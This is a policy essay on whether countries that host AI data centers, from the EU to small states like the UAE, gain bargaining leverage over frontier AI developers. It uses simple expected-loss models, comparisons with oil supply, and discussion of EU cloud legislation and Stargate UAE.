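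A host state can see how much electricity a site uses and how many chips go into it. This may be enough to notice a large training run, because thousands of chips start and stop work together, making the site's power use jump. Power use from serving customers follows the time of day more closely. But reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success, consists largely of running the model, so from outside it can look much like customer use. An internal test may use too few chips to notice.

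To learn more, the government has to ask someone. The data center's operator may know only which company rents the space. The cloud company knows who uses its chips and for how long, but often not what they compute. Police could seize the servers, but the data on them may be encrypted, and the keys may be in another country.

A host state can require cloud companies to find out when their customers are training large models. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report when foreign customers train large models that could help with cyberattacks. With a similar rule, another host state could learn that a training run was under way. It would still need the developer's test results or its own access to the model to find out what the model could do.

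Without such information, a host can use only blunt measures. New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on data-center permits in the summer of 2026, according to Faegre Drinker. Such a pause can keep a new site from opening, but it applies equally to developers whether or not they test their models carefully.

The developer can also move the sensitive work elsewhere. Training runs and internal experiments are easier to move than a service that has to respond quickly, although few other sites may be able to host a run that needs a gigawatt campus. A developer that expected intrusive questions could keep its unreleased models in the United States and use its foreign sites only to serve customers. It might do so anyway to protect the weights from theft. The host would then have authority over the inference on its territory, but if the customers were local, it could already have regulated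 that service as a market state.

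## Does hosting add anything to the bargaining power of a large market?

A large market that also hosts data centers can threaten to bar a developer from selling there and to shut down the computers the developer uses in its territory. The second threat adds bargaining power mainly when a demand is hard to meet or computing is scarce. A developer that fears losing the market's customers will already accept most demands that are easy to meet, and a developer that has lost those customers needs fewer computers.

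A simple model shows why. For a single threat, a developer complies when *p* × *L* > *c*. With two threats, the condition becomes

*p* × *M* + *q* × *H* > *c*

The cost of complying is still *c*. *M* is the profit the developer earns in the market, and *H* is what it would lose if the state closed its sites there. The chance of exclusion from the market is *p*, and the chance of a closure is *q*.

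A hypothetical developer sells $40 billion of services a year, 15 percent of them in a state like the EU. It keeps 40 percent of its sales after paying for computing, so it earns $2.4 billion a year in that state. It rents 1,000 megawatts to serve its customers worldwide, 100 of them at a site in the state. That site supports $4 billion in annual sales and $1.6 billion in profit. If the developer refuses a demand from the state, it expects a 25 percent chance of being excluded from the market for a year and a 25 percent chance of the site being closed for a year. It stops paying rent on any computing it no longer uses.

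### When does hosting change the developer's decision?

Suppose the state asks for safety tests and reports that cost $50 million. The threat of exclusion alone carries an expected loss of $600 million, so the developer complies. It would comply even if it put the chance of exclusion at only 3 percent. Adding the threat of closure raises the expected loss to $1 billion but doesn't change the decision. Most of the AI Act's duties for models are probably cheap enough that the threat of exclusion is sufficient to secure compliance.

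Now suppose the state wants the developer to hold back a new model worldwide until it passes a demanding test, and the delay would cost the developer $800 million. The threat of exclusion is no longer enough, but adding the threat of closure raises the expected loss above the cost of the delay, so the developer complies.

In this example, hosting changes the developer's decision only for demands that would cost it between $600 million and $1 billion. Even without any data centers, the state could have secured compliance with the $800 million demand by convincing the developer that the chance of exclusion was 34 percent instead of 25 percent. A government that already has a large market may find that easier than attracting a new 100-megawatt site.

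A demand about unreleased models works differently. Suppose the state passes a broad law under which any developer with local customers must let inspectors test its internal models and stop using any that fail. The developer expects compliance to slow its research and cost it $3 billion over a year. It earns only $2.4 billion a year in the state, so it would rather leave than comply, even if exclusion were certain. Once it has no customers there, the law no longer applies and it keeps using the model. The state loses the developer's chatbot and still cannot inspect the model it was worried about.

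If the internal model runs at a data center inside the state, the government can forbid it there even if the developer has no local customers, so the developer can't escape the rule just by leaving the market. But it can move the model. If moving it to Texas costs $200 million and complying with the rule costs $3 billion, the developer will move it, and the government's inspectors will never test it. The inspectors would have a better chance with a training run that needed a gigawatt campus and couldn't be moved to another site.

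### When is a threat to go elsewhere worth anything?

Companies often remind governments that they have other options. Whether this improves their terms depends on how good the other options are.

Suppose two equally patient people must agree on how to divide $100, and one of them could instead walk away and get $30 from somebody else. A common method in economics gives that person the $30 plus half of the remaining $70, for a total of $65. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compares this method with an analysis of the offers that strategic bargainers would make. The strategic analysis predicts an even split, as if the $30 did not exist, because a threat to give up $50 for $30 is not credible. If the outside offer were $60, the other person would have to match it, but would not have to pay the $80 that the common method predicts. In the experiment, the strategic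 prediction performed well against that of the common method.

The same reasoning applies to the developer. If it left the state, it might earn $1 billion a year by using the freed computers for customers elsewhere. But it earns $2.35 billion if it stays and pays $50 million for the tests, so the state has no reason to soften the demand. Even an alternative worth $2 billion would not help the developer. Its outside option helps only when a demand is so expensive that the developer would leave.

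The power to close data centers is a second threat rather than an outside option, but it can be irrelevant for a similar reason. If a developer would already comply to keep access to the market, the added threat of closure doesn't change its decision.

Bargaining power also depends on what each side loses during a dispute, since the side that loses more each week has more reason to settle. A market state can impose losses on a developer by restricting its model while an investigation continues. A host state can do so less openly, for example by delaying the permit for a data-center expansion.

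### Why can't the government add the two losses together?

The formula adds the loss of the market to the loss of the sites. This sum is correct if the state would carry out one threat or the other, but overstates the damage if the state carries out both.

In the example, customers in the state use 150 of the developer's 1,000 megawatts. If the state excludes the developer and also closes the 100-megawatt site, the developer has 900 megawatts left and needs only 850 to serve its remaining customers. It therefore loses $2.4 billion in profit, the same amount it would lose from exclusion alone.

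This changes the result for the $800 million demand. If the developer expects a 25 percent chance of a complete break, in which the state both excludes it from the market and closes its site, its expected loss is only $600 million and it refuses. It would comply if the state decided on each measure separately, because its expected loss would then be $900 million. Hosting therefore helps the state most when it can close a site and still keep the threat of market exclusion. The overlap also matters for the rule on internal models. The separate costs of exclusion and closure add up to $4 billion, which is more than the $3 billion cost of complying, but a complete break costs only $2.4 billion, so the developer still leaves.

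If a developer has exactly as much computing capacity as it needs, a complete break with the state means it loses the larger of the market and the data centers, rather than the sum of the two. Closing the data centers adds to the loss only if they have more capacity than the state's own customers use. The EU's data centers probably don't, since the EU has at least 15 percent of the world AI market but less than 5 percent of the high-performance AI compute. An individual developer could still have an unusually large share of its computers there.

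But developers rarely have exactly as much computing capacity as they need. The next table shows the loss over a year if the same developer has customers waiting or spare computers in other countries.

| The developer's position | Exclusion only | Closure only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing matches demand | $2.4 billion | $1.6 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Waiting customers elsewhere could use another 150 MW | $0 | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
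| 100 MW of spare capacity elsewhere | $2.4 billion | $0 | $2.4 billion |

Excluding the developer from the market costs it nothing if enough other customers are waiting to buy the freed 150 megawatts at the same price. Closing the data centers costs it almost nothing if it has enough spare computers abroad to serve the same people. The threat of exclusion is therefore strongest when chips are plentiful, while the threat of closure is strongest when they are scarce.

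The model's best argument for hosting is that a state that can threaten both market access and hosting is protected against changes in the supply of computing, which it cannot control. Microsoft's chief executive has described a shortage of power, which suggests that the industry was recently closer to the second row than the third. Exclusion from Europe might therefore have cost a developer less than its European revenue implies.

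The table overstates how easily one set of computers or customers can replace another. A developer might find enough users in India to fill its servers, but at lower prices, and it might also lose multinational customers everywhere. Scattered spare chips cannot always replace a training cluster.

### How could data centers strengthen a large market's hand?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that sunk capital makes a company easier to regulate. They also point out that a host can tax the operator, require cloud companies to work with local partners and encourage them to share knowledge. But a large market can do some of this without hosting, by setting conditions for sales.

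Inspection may be more useful. The chance of exclusion, *p*, depends on how likely the regulator is to discover a violation and how likely it is to punish one. If the AI Office would discover a violation 20 percent of the time and exclude the developer in half of those cases, *p* is 10 percent. If visits to a local site raised the discovery rate to 40 percent, *p* and the developer's expected loss from the market threat would both double. Hosting could therefore add leverage even if the government never closed a data center.

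How much hosting adds depends on what inspectors can learn by visiting a data center. They can check whether the building is secure, but not necessarily what a model can do, and the Commission can already demand remote access to a model and its servers.

Data centers are also assets that a government could seize to collect a fine. Under the EU treaties, national courts can enforce the Commission's fines, so in principle a developer that refused to pay could lose property in Europe. For the invented developer, the maximum AI Act fine would be $1.2 billion. But its European customers pay it $500 million a month, and a court that could redirect those payments would collect the whole fine in less than three months. A data center would matter more if the developer had already left the market and had no European payments to redirect.

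Even then, the property may belong to somebody else. A court could not normally take Amazon's chips to pay Anthropic's fine.

The Recursive, a technology news site, argues more broadly that Europe needs infrastructure to back up its rules, an "Infrastructure Effect" to support the Brussels Effect. It says access to European customers was a strong incentive in fields such as privacy, but frontier AI depends on chips, electricity and data centers, which no law can create. Private AI investment in the United States is nearly ten times as large as in the EU. The Recursive believes leadership increasingly belongs to whoever owns the infrastructure.

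That is a good argument about who will lead in AI, but it is less convincing about leverage, because a government can regulate an industry without leading it. Italy made OpenAI change ChatGPT without owning a comparable model or hosting the company's computers. The Recursive also says that a government needs to control only one critical link in the supply chain to have influence, and access to several hundred million customers may be such a link.

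A data center in Europe may not be a European asset. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the example of a Microsoft data center in Kenya, which would still be a largely foreign operation. A Frankfurt site full of American chips would have the same weakness.

Local computing might help Europe more by making it less disruptive to exclude a developer. If the EU barred a popular chatbot today, hospitals and businesses would need a replacement and computers to run it. With enough spare capacity under European control, in data centers the developer doesn't use, they could switch to a French model or one whose weights are public. The developer would then have more reason to believe the threat, and *p* would rise.

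Europe is far from that position in cloud computing. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed regulation, says that three non-European companies control over 70 percent of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered. These companies also sell or host models from American developers, so a serious dispute over a model could put Europe in conflict with the companies it would rely on for replacement computing.

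### What does the EU plan to build?

The Commission published the proposal in June 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it. Its stated aim is to at least triple the EU's data-center capacity by 2030, although the timeline elsewhere in the document is five to seven years. By 2035, the EU should have all the computing it needs.

Member states that are adding capacity would have to designate "acceleration zones" for data centers. Each zone would have a ready-made permit covering the approvals that such projects usually need, apart from the grid connection. The European Commission wants operators everywhere in the EU to be able to get all their permits in under 18 months by 2030. It could also name some projects as strategic, making them eligible for public support.

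Long waits for grid connections make the need for speed clear. A new data center can wait up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany, and three to five in Spain, according to figures that Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected, mostly from the International Energy Agency. A Euronews commentary (2026) argues that the EU could not triple its data-center capacity without "intrusive market engineering", and that the proposal is just that.

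An earlier plan shows how slowly this can go. The EU has promised up to five "gigafactories," each with around 100,000 AI chips. In June 2025, the Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building them, but a year later construction had not begun. By comparison, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, went from its first delivery of chips to an estimated 100,000 in about six months.

Tripling Europe's data-center capacity would probably not give it much more leverage over frontier developers. If the EU has 5 percent of the world's AI compute and tripled it while capacity elsewhere stayed the same, its share would rise to about 14 percent. Even in that unlikely case, its share of compute would only roughly match its share of the market. The tripling target also covers data centers in general, many of which will store files or run ordinary business software.

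The gigafactories are for European businesses and researchers. OpenAI does not use them, so the EU could not hurt it by closing one. A gigafactory might, however, help a European company build an alternative to OpenAI's models, and the proposal supports this directly by reserving public computing time for European "frontier AI priority projects."

### Could courting data centers make the EU a weaker regulator?

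A government that wants a developer's investment has one more thing to lose in a dispute. Suppose the state in the example hopes the developer will build a second site. The developer notices this and lowers its estimate of the chance of exclusion from 25 to 15 percent. It puts the chance that the state will close the existing site at 10 percent. The state can now make two threats, but its bargaining position is weaker because the developer's expected loss from refusing is at most $520 million, compared with $600 million when the state had no data centers and wanted none.

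The Commission could face this conflict inside a single department. Its directorate-general for digital policy, DG CNECT, contains the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against OpenAI and Anthropic. DG CNECT would also help carry out the Cloud and AI Development Act and monitor whether Europe is getting enough computing capacity. Officials can separate the two tasks, but a company planning a large European campus would have an obvious opportunity to raise its problems with the AI Act.

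According to the proposal, the shortage of computing makes the EU less attractive to technology investors. A developer could reply that strict AI rules do the same. OpenAI made a similar argument in Britain when it named copyright rules as an obstacle to Stargate UK.

A large market is less exposed to such pressure than Britain was, because a developer needs some computers near its customers even if it is unhappy with the Commission. The EU would have to worry more about losing training clusters, which can be farther away.

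Public opinion may also make a dispute less damaging for a government, which may lose few votes by turning away a data center if residents already object to its demand for water and power. Euronews' *What is the EU doing to regulate data centre expansion?* (2026) notes that the expansion would use more resources and harm the environment.

In the EU, the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for models, but national and local authorities grant most permits for data centers. If Sweden closed a site to support the Commission in a dispute, it would lose the jobs and tax revenue, while all 27 member states would share any benefit. The developer's next project might go to Finland. Closure is therefore probably less likely than it would be in a single country of the same size, and a developer knows the Commission cannot count on it.

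The proposed act would bring the two closer together, since the Commission would choose the strategic projects and could, in theory, favor companies with a good record on AI safety. But the conditions for acceleration zones in the proposal's preamble concern matters such as energy, the environment and fair competition. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that governments able to shorten approval times will have considerable freedom to shape their bargains with developers, but the possible conditions they give as examples are clean energy, investment in the grid and tax commitments.

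### Can a law turn customers into local data centers?

The government of a large market can use its control over market access to become a host as well, without waiting for developers to choose to locate there. Through data-localization rules, it can require them to keep local customers' data, or the computers that process it, within its territory. Developers that want those customers then build or rent computers there.

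The Cloud and AI Development Act would do this for public bodies. It defines four "assurance levels" for cloud services. The law firm Pinsent Masons summarizes them as ranging from basic data localization at Level 1 to full insulation from foreign legal and operational control at Level 4. Every public buyer would have to require at least Level 1. For work important to public order, the buyer would have to choose a service at a higher level, depending on a risk assessment.

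At Level 1, a provider must keep its infrastructure, assets and customer data in the EU. A provider controlled by a foreign company must also guarantee that it does not have to report unexploited security flaws to a foreign government. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the large American cloud companies can broadly meet these conditions with their existing European operations. The Commission assumes that about 70 percent of current public-sector workloads would need only this level.

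These rules would affect some uses of frontier AI. The proposal counts on-demand access to a remotely hosted AI system as a cloud service, but not the system itself or the model behind it. A ministry that bought a chatbot for its staff would therefore have to choose one that ran in the EU. The rules would not cover how the developer trained the model or require private customers to buy local services.

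The amount of new hosting could be small. If public bodies made up a tenth of the hypothetical developer's sales in the state, they would use 15 of the 150 megawatts that serve its customers there. The developer already has 100 megawatts in the state, so it could serve them without building anything.

A localization rule for *all* customers would have a much larger effect, because the developer would need 150 megawatts inside the state. In a complete break, it would lose both the customers and the computers that served them. If its computing had matched demand, the loss would be $2.4 billion, as before. If it had customers waiting elsewhere, the loss would rise from $1.6 billion, with the original 100-megawatt site, to $2.4 billion, because the state could close the computers that the developer would otherwise have used to serve them. Localization would therefore restore the leverage that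 the state loses over market access when chips are scarce.

The state would need a law that allowed it to close the site or stop the site from serving foreigners, and the AI Act gives it neither power.

#### What would localization cost?

Developers save money by sharing computers among regions, because demand peaks at different hours in, for example, Europe and California. Suppose a strict rule reserved certain computers for European customers, and these were busy only 50 percent of the time, rather than the 70 percent assumed in the Carnegie model. The developer would need 210 megawatts instead of 150 to do the same work. At the model's initial rental price of about $24 million a year per megawatt, the extra 60 megawatts would cost about $1.4 billion a year.

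That would reduce the developer's profit in the state from $2.4 billion to about $1 billion, unless it raised its prices. A 25 percent chance of exclusion would then have an expected cost of only about $240 million. The state would have created a new threat but weakened its original one by making the market less profitable.

A looser rule would cost the developer much less. If European data had to stay in Europe but the computers could also serve other people, the developer could use them for American customers or its own research when European demand was low. Level 1 seems closer to this, since it concerns where the provider keeps its infrastructure and data. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes the lower levels as requiring an establishment in the EU, local data and openness about subcontractors.

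A strict hosting rule may also hurt customers in other ways. If it took effect while data centers were still waiting for grid connections, a developer might delay its service in Europe or offer Europeans a smaller model that needed fewer chips. Firms that couldn't afford local servers might stay out, which would leave the market to the largest cloud companies.

The EU plan also has political drawbacks. CCIA, an industry group backed by the large cloud companies, called it discriminatory and unworkable, according to Fierce Network's *Sovereignty plays starring role in EU plan to triple data center capacity*. The trade monitor Global Trade Alert's *EU* (2026) entry on the proposal lists four measures as likely to harm foreign businesses, including an incentive to use local content. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from its research service, reports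 support from several European groups and complaints of discrimination mostly from outside the EU. The Commission defends the plan by arguing that international procurement rules allow restrictions necessary to protect public order.

The higher assurance levels could eventually reduce the EU's leverage over American developers. They are meant to move sensitive work to services that foreign governments cannot control or interrupt, and the Commission wants European cloud providers to gain market share by 2035. If American developers lost European customers as a result, they would lose less business by being excluded. Excluding them would also disrupt the EU less, because its hospitals and ministries would already be using other services.

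## Why might a small country with many data centers be in a different position?

A country of five million people has almost no sales to withhold from a developer. In the previous section's example, the developer earned $2.4 billion a year in a state like the EU. At the same spending per person, it would earn about $27 million a year in the small country. If the country demanded safety tests that cost $50 million, the developer would lose less by leaving, even if it were certain to be excluded for refusing.

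The small country could still ask for tests that the EU already requires, because the developer would only have to send a second copy of the results. It would need to use its data centers as leverage to get anything more. Suppose the country hosts 100 of the developer's 1,000 megawatts. If the developer has no spare capacity, closing that site for a year would cost the developer $1.6 billion, about sixty times what it earns from the country's customers.

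### Why might a small host be stronger than its size suggests?

The country's own customers would need less than 2 of the site's 100 megawatts, and the rest would serve people abroad. A developer that stopped selling in the country would therefore still need nearly all of the site's capacity, whereas leaving a large market would reduce its computing needs by much more.

The government also risks less. If it closes the site, its hospitals and students can keep using the chatbot through servers in another country. If the developer retaliated by withdrawing the service, five million people would lose it, compared with 450 million in the EU.

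A single site can also provide a large share of a developer's computing power. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its power relative to Nvidia's H100. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 for the Amazon campus that Anthropic uses in Indiana. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), also from Epoch AI, estimates Anthropic's total at 1.19 million, so the campus provided roughly 40 percent. The total is uncertain, so the share could be anywhere from 27 to 56 percent. With about seven million residents, Indiana would be a minor market for Anthropic if it were an independent country, but probably its most important host.

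That share falls quickly unless the site grows as fast as the developer's total computing. The Indiana campus has since grown to 818,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year. If its computing has grown as fast, the campus now provides about a fifth of the total.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), with around 11 million people, is a good candidate for this position. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists the Stargate campus there as still under construction in November 2026 and projects it will have 1,000 megawatts of computing equipment in early 2028. That is more than half of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. But OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, the UAE campus would provide about 8 percent of the total.

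### What could make a small host weaker?

A gigawatt campus is a large investment for a small country. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Stargate UAE at $37.9 billion, about 7 percent of the UAE's annual output. In a country with an annual output of $250 billion, it would be 15 percent. But most of the money buys imported chips, so these percentages overstate how much the local economy would lose without the site.

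The case for an effect on the electricity grid is stronger. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent to the power that the computing equipment needs, and data centers typically run at 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. A campus with 1,000 megawatts of computing equipment would therefore draw roughly 700 to 1,200 megawatts on average. That would raise demand by 18 to 30 percent in a country that otherwise uses an average of 4,000 megawatts. In the United States, 1,000 megawatts is less than 0.2 percent of average demand, based on a comparison by Epoch AI (2025).

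If the utility has built power stations and lines for the campus, households may have to pay for them after it closes. But if electricity is scarce, closing the campus could lower their bills, and the government might find it easy to carry out a threat to do so.

Tax revenue from a data center also matters more to a small government. A site that paid $1 billion a year would provide 1 percent of the revenue of a government that collects $100 billion. If the developer notices this dependence and lowers its estimate of the chance of closure from 25 to 5 percent, its expected loss from closure of the 100-megawatt site falls from $400 million to $80 million. The developer would still accept the $50 million tests to avoid that loss, but not much else.

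The host might also struggle to find another tenant. Few companies could fill a gigawatt campus, since Anthropic's entire capacity at the end of 2025 was about 1.4 gigawatts. A replacement may come quickly when computing is scarce, as happened at Nscale's site in Norway. Epoch AI reports that rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. But a new tenant would probably ask for better terms after seeing the government close its predecessor's site.

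#### Who would bear the loss?

Since OpenAI rents its chips, a closure would also hurt the chips' owner. At Stargate UAE, the likely owner is G42, an Emirati AI company with close ties to the government. By the earlier estimates of rent and profit margins, closing a full gigawatt there would cost OpenAI about $1.3 billion a month if it could stop paying rent. G42 would lose more, about $2 billion a month in rent.

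An American cloud company would bear that loss if it owned the chips. But it might then move the developer's work to another country and make less important customers wait. In that case, the host country would have put pressure on Microsoft, for example, while OpenAI carried on much as before. Microsoft could ask OpenAI to meet the country's demands, but it may have no contractual right to insist.

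### How large a share of the world's computing does a host need?

In *Datacenter Delusions* (2025), the AI policy analyst Anton Leicht asked whether a country could become an "AI oil state" by selling computing to the rest of the world. A major oil power in the 2010s controlled around 5 percent of world production, which Leicht uses as a rough benchmark for computing. A host country might need a larger share because it has no equivalent of OPEC to coordinate with other hosts, or a smaller one because nobody can stockpile computing, so a cut in supply has immediate effects.

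Leicht found that almost no middle power was on course to reach 5 percent. The main exception was the UAE, which might reach 5 to 10 percent in the best case. The EU's planned gigafactories and France's projects together would reach perhaps 2 percent in early 2027.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues are more optimistic about hosts' leverage. They compare hosts to OPEC and argue that a single country or coordinated bloc needs only a single-digit percentage share of capacity that it can credibly take offline.

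The two positions are closer than they seem, since 5 percent is itself a single-digit share. Leicht asks what would make a country a major power in the market, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues ask what would hurt developers. A country's share could be too small to make it a major power but large enough to hurt developers.

Much of the power Leicht describes would also be over other governments. A country with spare computing capacity could sell it at a high price to states that had fallen behind, much as Qatar gained influence in Germany when Germany needed gas after Russia's attack on Ukraine. It could also threaten to change sides in a conflict between the United States and China. Neither kind of leverage would necessarily help it get OpenAI to run a safety test.

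#### Are the forecasts still on track?

Leicht thought the UAE could plausibly have about 2 million H100-equivalents through 2026. Stargate UAE should eventually have that many, but Epoch AI now projects that this will take until early 2028.

The delay matters because capacity elsewhere is growing. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. According to its *AI chips*, world capacity recently grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, there would be about 42 million at the end of 2026, and a campus with 2 million would have almost 5 percent of the total. In early 2028 there would be about 135 million, and the same campus would have 1.5 percent. If growth slowed to a doubling each year after 2026, the campus's share in early 2028 would be about 2 percent.

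The UAE has other data centers and could build more, so its share may be higher. But at the faster growth rate, it would need more than three campuses of this size to reach 5 percent by early 2028. The European forecast looks optimistic too, given the gigafactories' slow start.

Only a few small countries can host a large share of the world's AI computing at once. The United States and China have received 82 percent of the AI computing acquired since 2022. The remaining 18 percent is enough for three countries to have 5 percent each, which would leave 3 percent for all the others.

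### How quickly could the world replace 5 percent?

Suppose a host with 5 percent of the world's AI computing switches everything off, while new chips continue to come into service elsewhere at the planned rate. The time needed to replace the lost capacity, in years, is

*t* = ln(1 + *s*) / ln(*g*)

Here *s* is the share of the world's computing that the host removes, and *g* is the factor by which world capacity grows in a year. With *s* at 0.05 and *g* at 2.6, the time is 0.051 years, or 2.7 weeks. Epoch AI earlier estimated growth at 3.3 times a year, which would shorten the time to 2.1 weeks. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, the time would be a little over six weeks.

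Lost oil supply takes much longer to replace. If world production grows by about 1 percent a year, replacing 5 percent takes roughly five years of growth. Importers can draw on reserves and other producers' spare wells in the meantime, but they cannot expect ordinary growth to make up the loss within a month.

The calculation understates the loss. Customers have already reserved many of the new chips, so using them to replace the lost ones would leave some customers with fewer than they reserved. The chips also need buildings with power, and the sites now under construction may have no room for more. The world could therefore add as many chips as it lost within three weeks and still have less computing than planned. If it added only the chips already planned, the gap after a year would be about 2 percent of the total.

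A 5 percent cut would probably raise prices and badly disrupt some companies, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect. But an oil producer can keep up the pressure for years, which the host would find much harder.

### Why does the developer's own share matter more?

A host country doesn't need to affect the world market to get something it wants from one developer. The table compares two developers, each with 1,000 megawatts of computing and the same sales and profits as in the earlier example. One keeps 2 percent of its computing in the country and the other 25 percent.

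| If the host closes the developer's sites | 2 percent in the country | 25 percent in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity lost | 20 MW | 250 MW |
| Profit lost in a year, with no spare capacity | $320 million | $4 billion |
| Expected loss at a 25 percent chance of closure | $80 million | $1 billion |
| Use of the remaining chips, if all chips normally run at 70 percent | 71 percent | 93 percent |
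| Time for the developer's planned growth to replace the loss | Five days | Eight weeks |

The last row assumes that the developer's computing grows fourfold each year and that all the new capacity is in other countries. If the developer had planned to expand at the closed sites, recovery would take longer.

If there were no spare capacity, both developers would accept the $50 million safety tests. Only the one with 25 percent of its computing in the country would accept the previous section's demand to delay a new model, which would cost $800 million. The host's share of world computing could be the same in both cases.

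A country can host a large share of one developer's computing while hosting a fairly small share of the world's. At the end of 2025, a quarter of OpenAI's computing was about 436,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.7 percent of the world's operational total. A quarter of Anthropic's was 1.9 percent, and a quarter of xAI's was 1 percent. A country hosting a quarter of one of these companies' computing could therefore have had considerable leverage over that company while falling well short of Leicht's benchmark.

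Leicht wrote in 2025 that most middle powers' projects aimed for 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents within two years. At the end of 2025, 500,000 would have been enough to supply a quarter of OpenAI's computing. But if OpenAI's computing quadruples in 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, a quarter will be about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A site that starts with 25 percent of a developer's computing and never expands will have about 6 percent once the developer's computing quadruples.

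The developer therefore has a simple defense, which is to build elsewhere and let the host's share shrink. It doesn't have to close any data centers or announce a dispute. To keep its leverage, the host has to keep attracting new construction, which is difficult if it has just used that leverage.

### Where does the comparison with oil fail?

Members of the International Energy Agency must keep oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. No similar reserve exists for AI computing, so a data-center closure would affect a developer with no spare capacity the same day.

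The developer could still pause some of its research. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If it lost a quarter of its computing, it could in principle halve its research computing and still serve all its customers.

The host can't store unused computing time either. Oil that a country leaves in the ground is still there next year, and a large producer may earn more by selling less at a higher price. If a chip sits idle for a month, its owner can't recover that month's rent, and data centers in other countries benefit from any rise in prices.

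Leicht suggests that a host could restrict supply less openly by citing energy shortages, necessary repairs or double bookings. This might avoid an open dispute, but repeated excuses would hurt the host's reputation for reliability, which it needs to win long contracts.

In one respect, hosting gives a country more leverage over a particular company than oil does. When Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States in 1973, American buyers could turn to other producers, and the price rose around the world. A host country can close one developer's data center and leave its competitors' running. The developer then loses customers to those competitors, which gives it more reason to settle than a price rise that affects everyone would.

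An oil producer also owns what it sells, whereas a data-center host has to import its chips. Stanford HAI notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A host that seized or closed a developer's site might have trouble buying the next generation of chips, especially if the developer's home government objected.

The host cannot wait long for new chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* points out that the industry grows so quickly that chips from the last two years would make up most of the world's computing even if older ones never wore out. If a host with 5 percent of the world's computing received no new chips, its share would fall to 1.9 percent after one year and 0.7 percent after two at the current growth rate.

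Leicht accepts that chips age but thinks the ability to get them running quickly and cheaply is a more lasting advantage. If Western democracies have plenty of chips but too few places with enough power, they may need a country that can install and power them. Leicht expects the UAE to take that role and thinks Saudi Arabia might. The EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea are poor candidates because of their high energy prices and regulatory barriers.

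## What have small host countries obtained so far?

Small countries that host data centers have obtained investment, advanced chips and more efficient data centers. There is no public sign that the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Norway, Ireland or Singapore has obtained a promise about the safety of AI models in return for hosting.

### What did the UAE give and get?

The UAE could offer American companies electricity and money. In late 2024, the AI policy publication Transformer cited a forecast that the world's AI data centers would need 130 gigawatts of extra power by 2030, while American generation would grow by only about 30 gigawatts. The Gulf states had built power plants quickly before, and their governments were eager to invest outside oil.

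In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the UAE and US governments announced a five-gigawatt data-center campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 would build the campus and operate it with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE, close enough for fast service.

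The campus's first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is planned for OpenAI. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported in December that the developer had completed two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. That capacity is about a tenth of what OpenAI had worldwide a year earlier. At its full five gigawatts, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

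The Emirati government mainly wanted Nvidia's AI chips, which it needed American export licenses to import. In return for the chips and other technology, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It also promised to prevent anyone from diverting the technology and to tighten checks on who uses the computers.

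The agreement reserves the campus's computing for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. This limits the UAE's leverage over OpenAI. If the government closed OpenAI's part of the campus, it could rent the space only to one of these providers, and not to a Chinese developer.

All the published security conditions are promises by the host. The UAE guaranteed that it would protect American technology, but the announcement sets no terms for how OpenAI should test its models or what it may run in Abu Dhabi.

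The UAE may gain more influence over OpenAI by investing in it. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and the use of AI in public services. Funds from the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). An investor can ask for information or voting rights before it pays. Those rights would cover the whole company, including models that never run in the Gulf, and would keep their value as the chips in Abu Dhabi aged. But OpenAI can also look for money elsewhere, and a fund that wants a share of a popular company may be reluctant to ask for conditions.

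### How did the war change the value of Gulf sites?

The UAE had presented itself as a safe place to build, but Iran undermined that claim in March 2026 when it struck Amazon's Gulf data centers in retaliation for American and Israeli air strikes. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that warned of an attack on Stargate UAE and included a map of its supposed location. The real site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war. *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) concludes that the Gulf states can still offer light regulation but "can no longer claim geopolitical stability".

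Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE would probably build a network of data centers around the country instead of the single 26-square-kilometer campus it had planned. Officials were considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. The first gigawatt would stay where it was, with extra protection.

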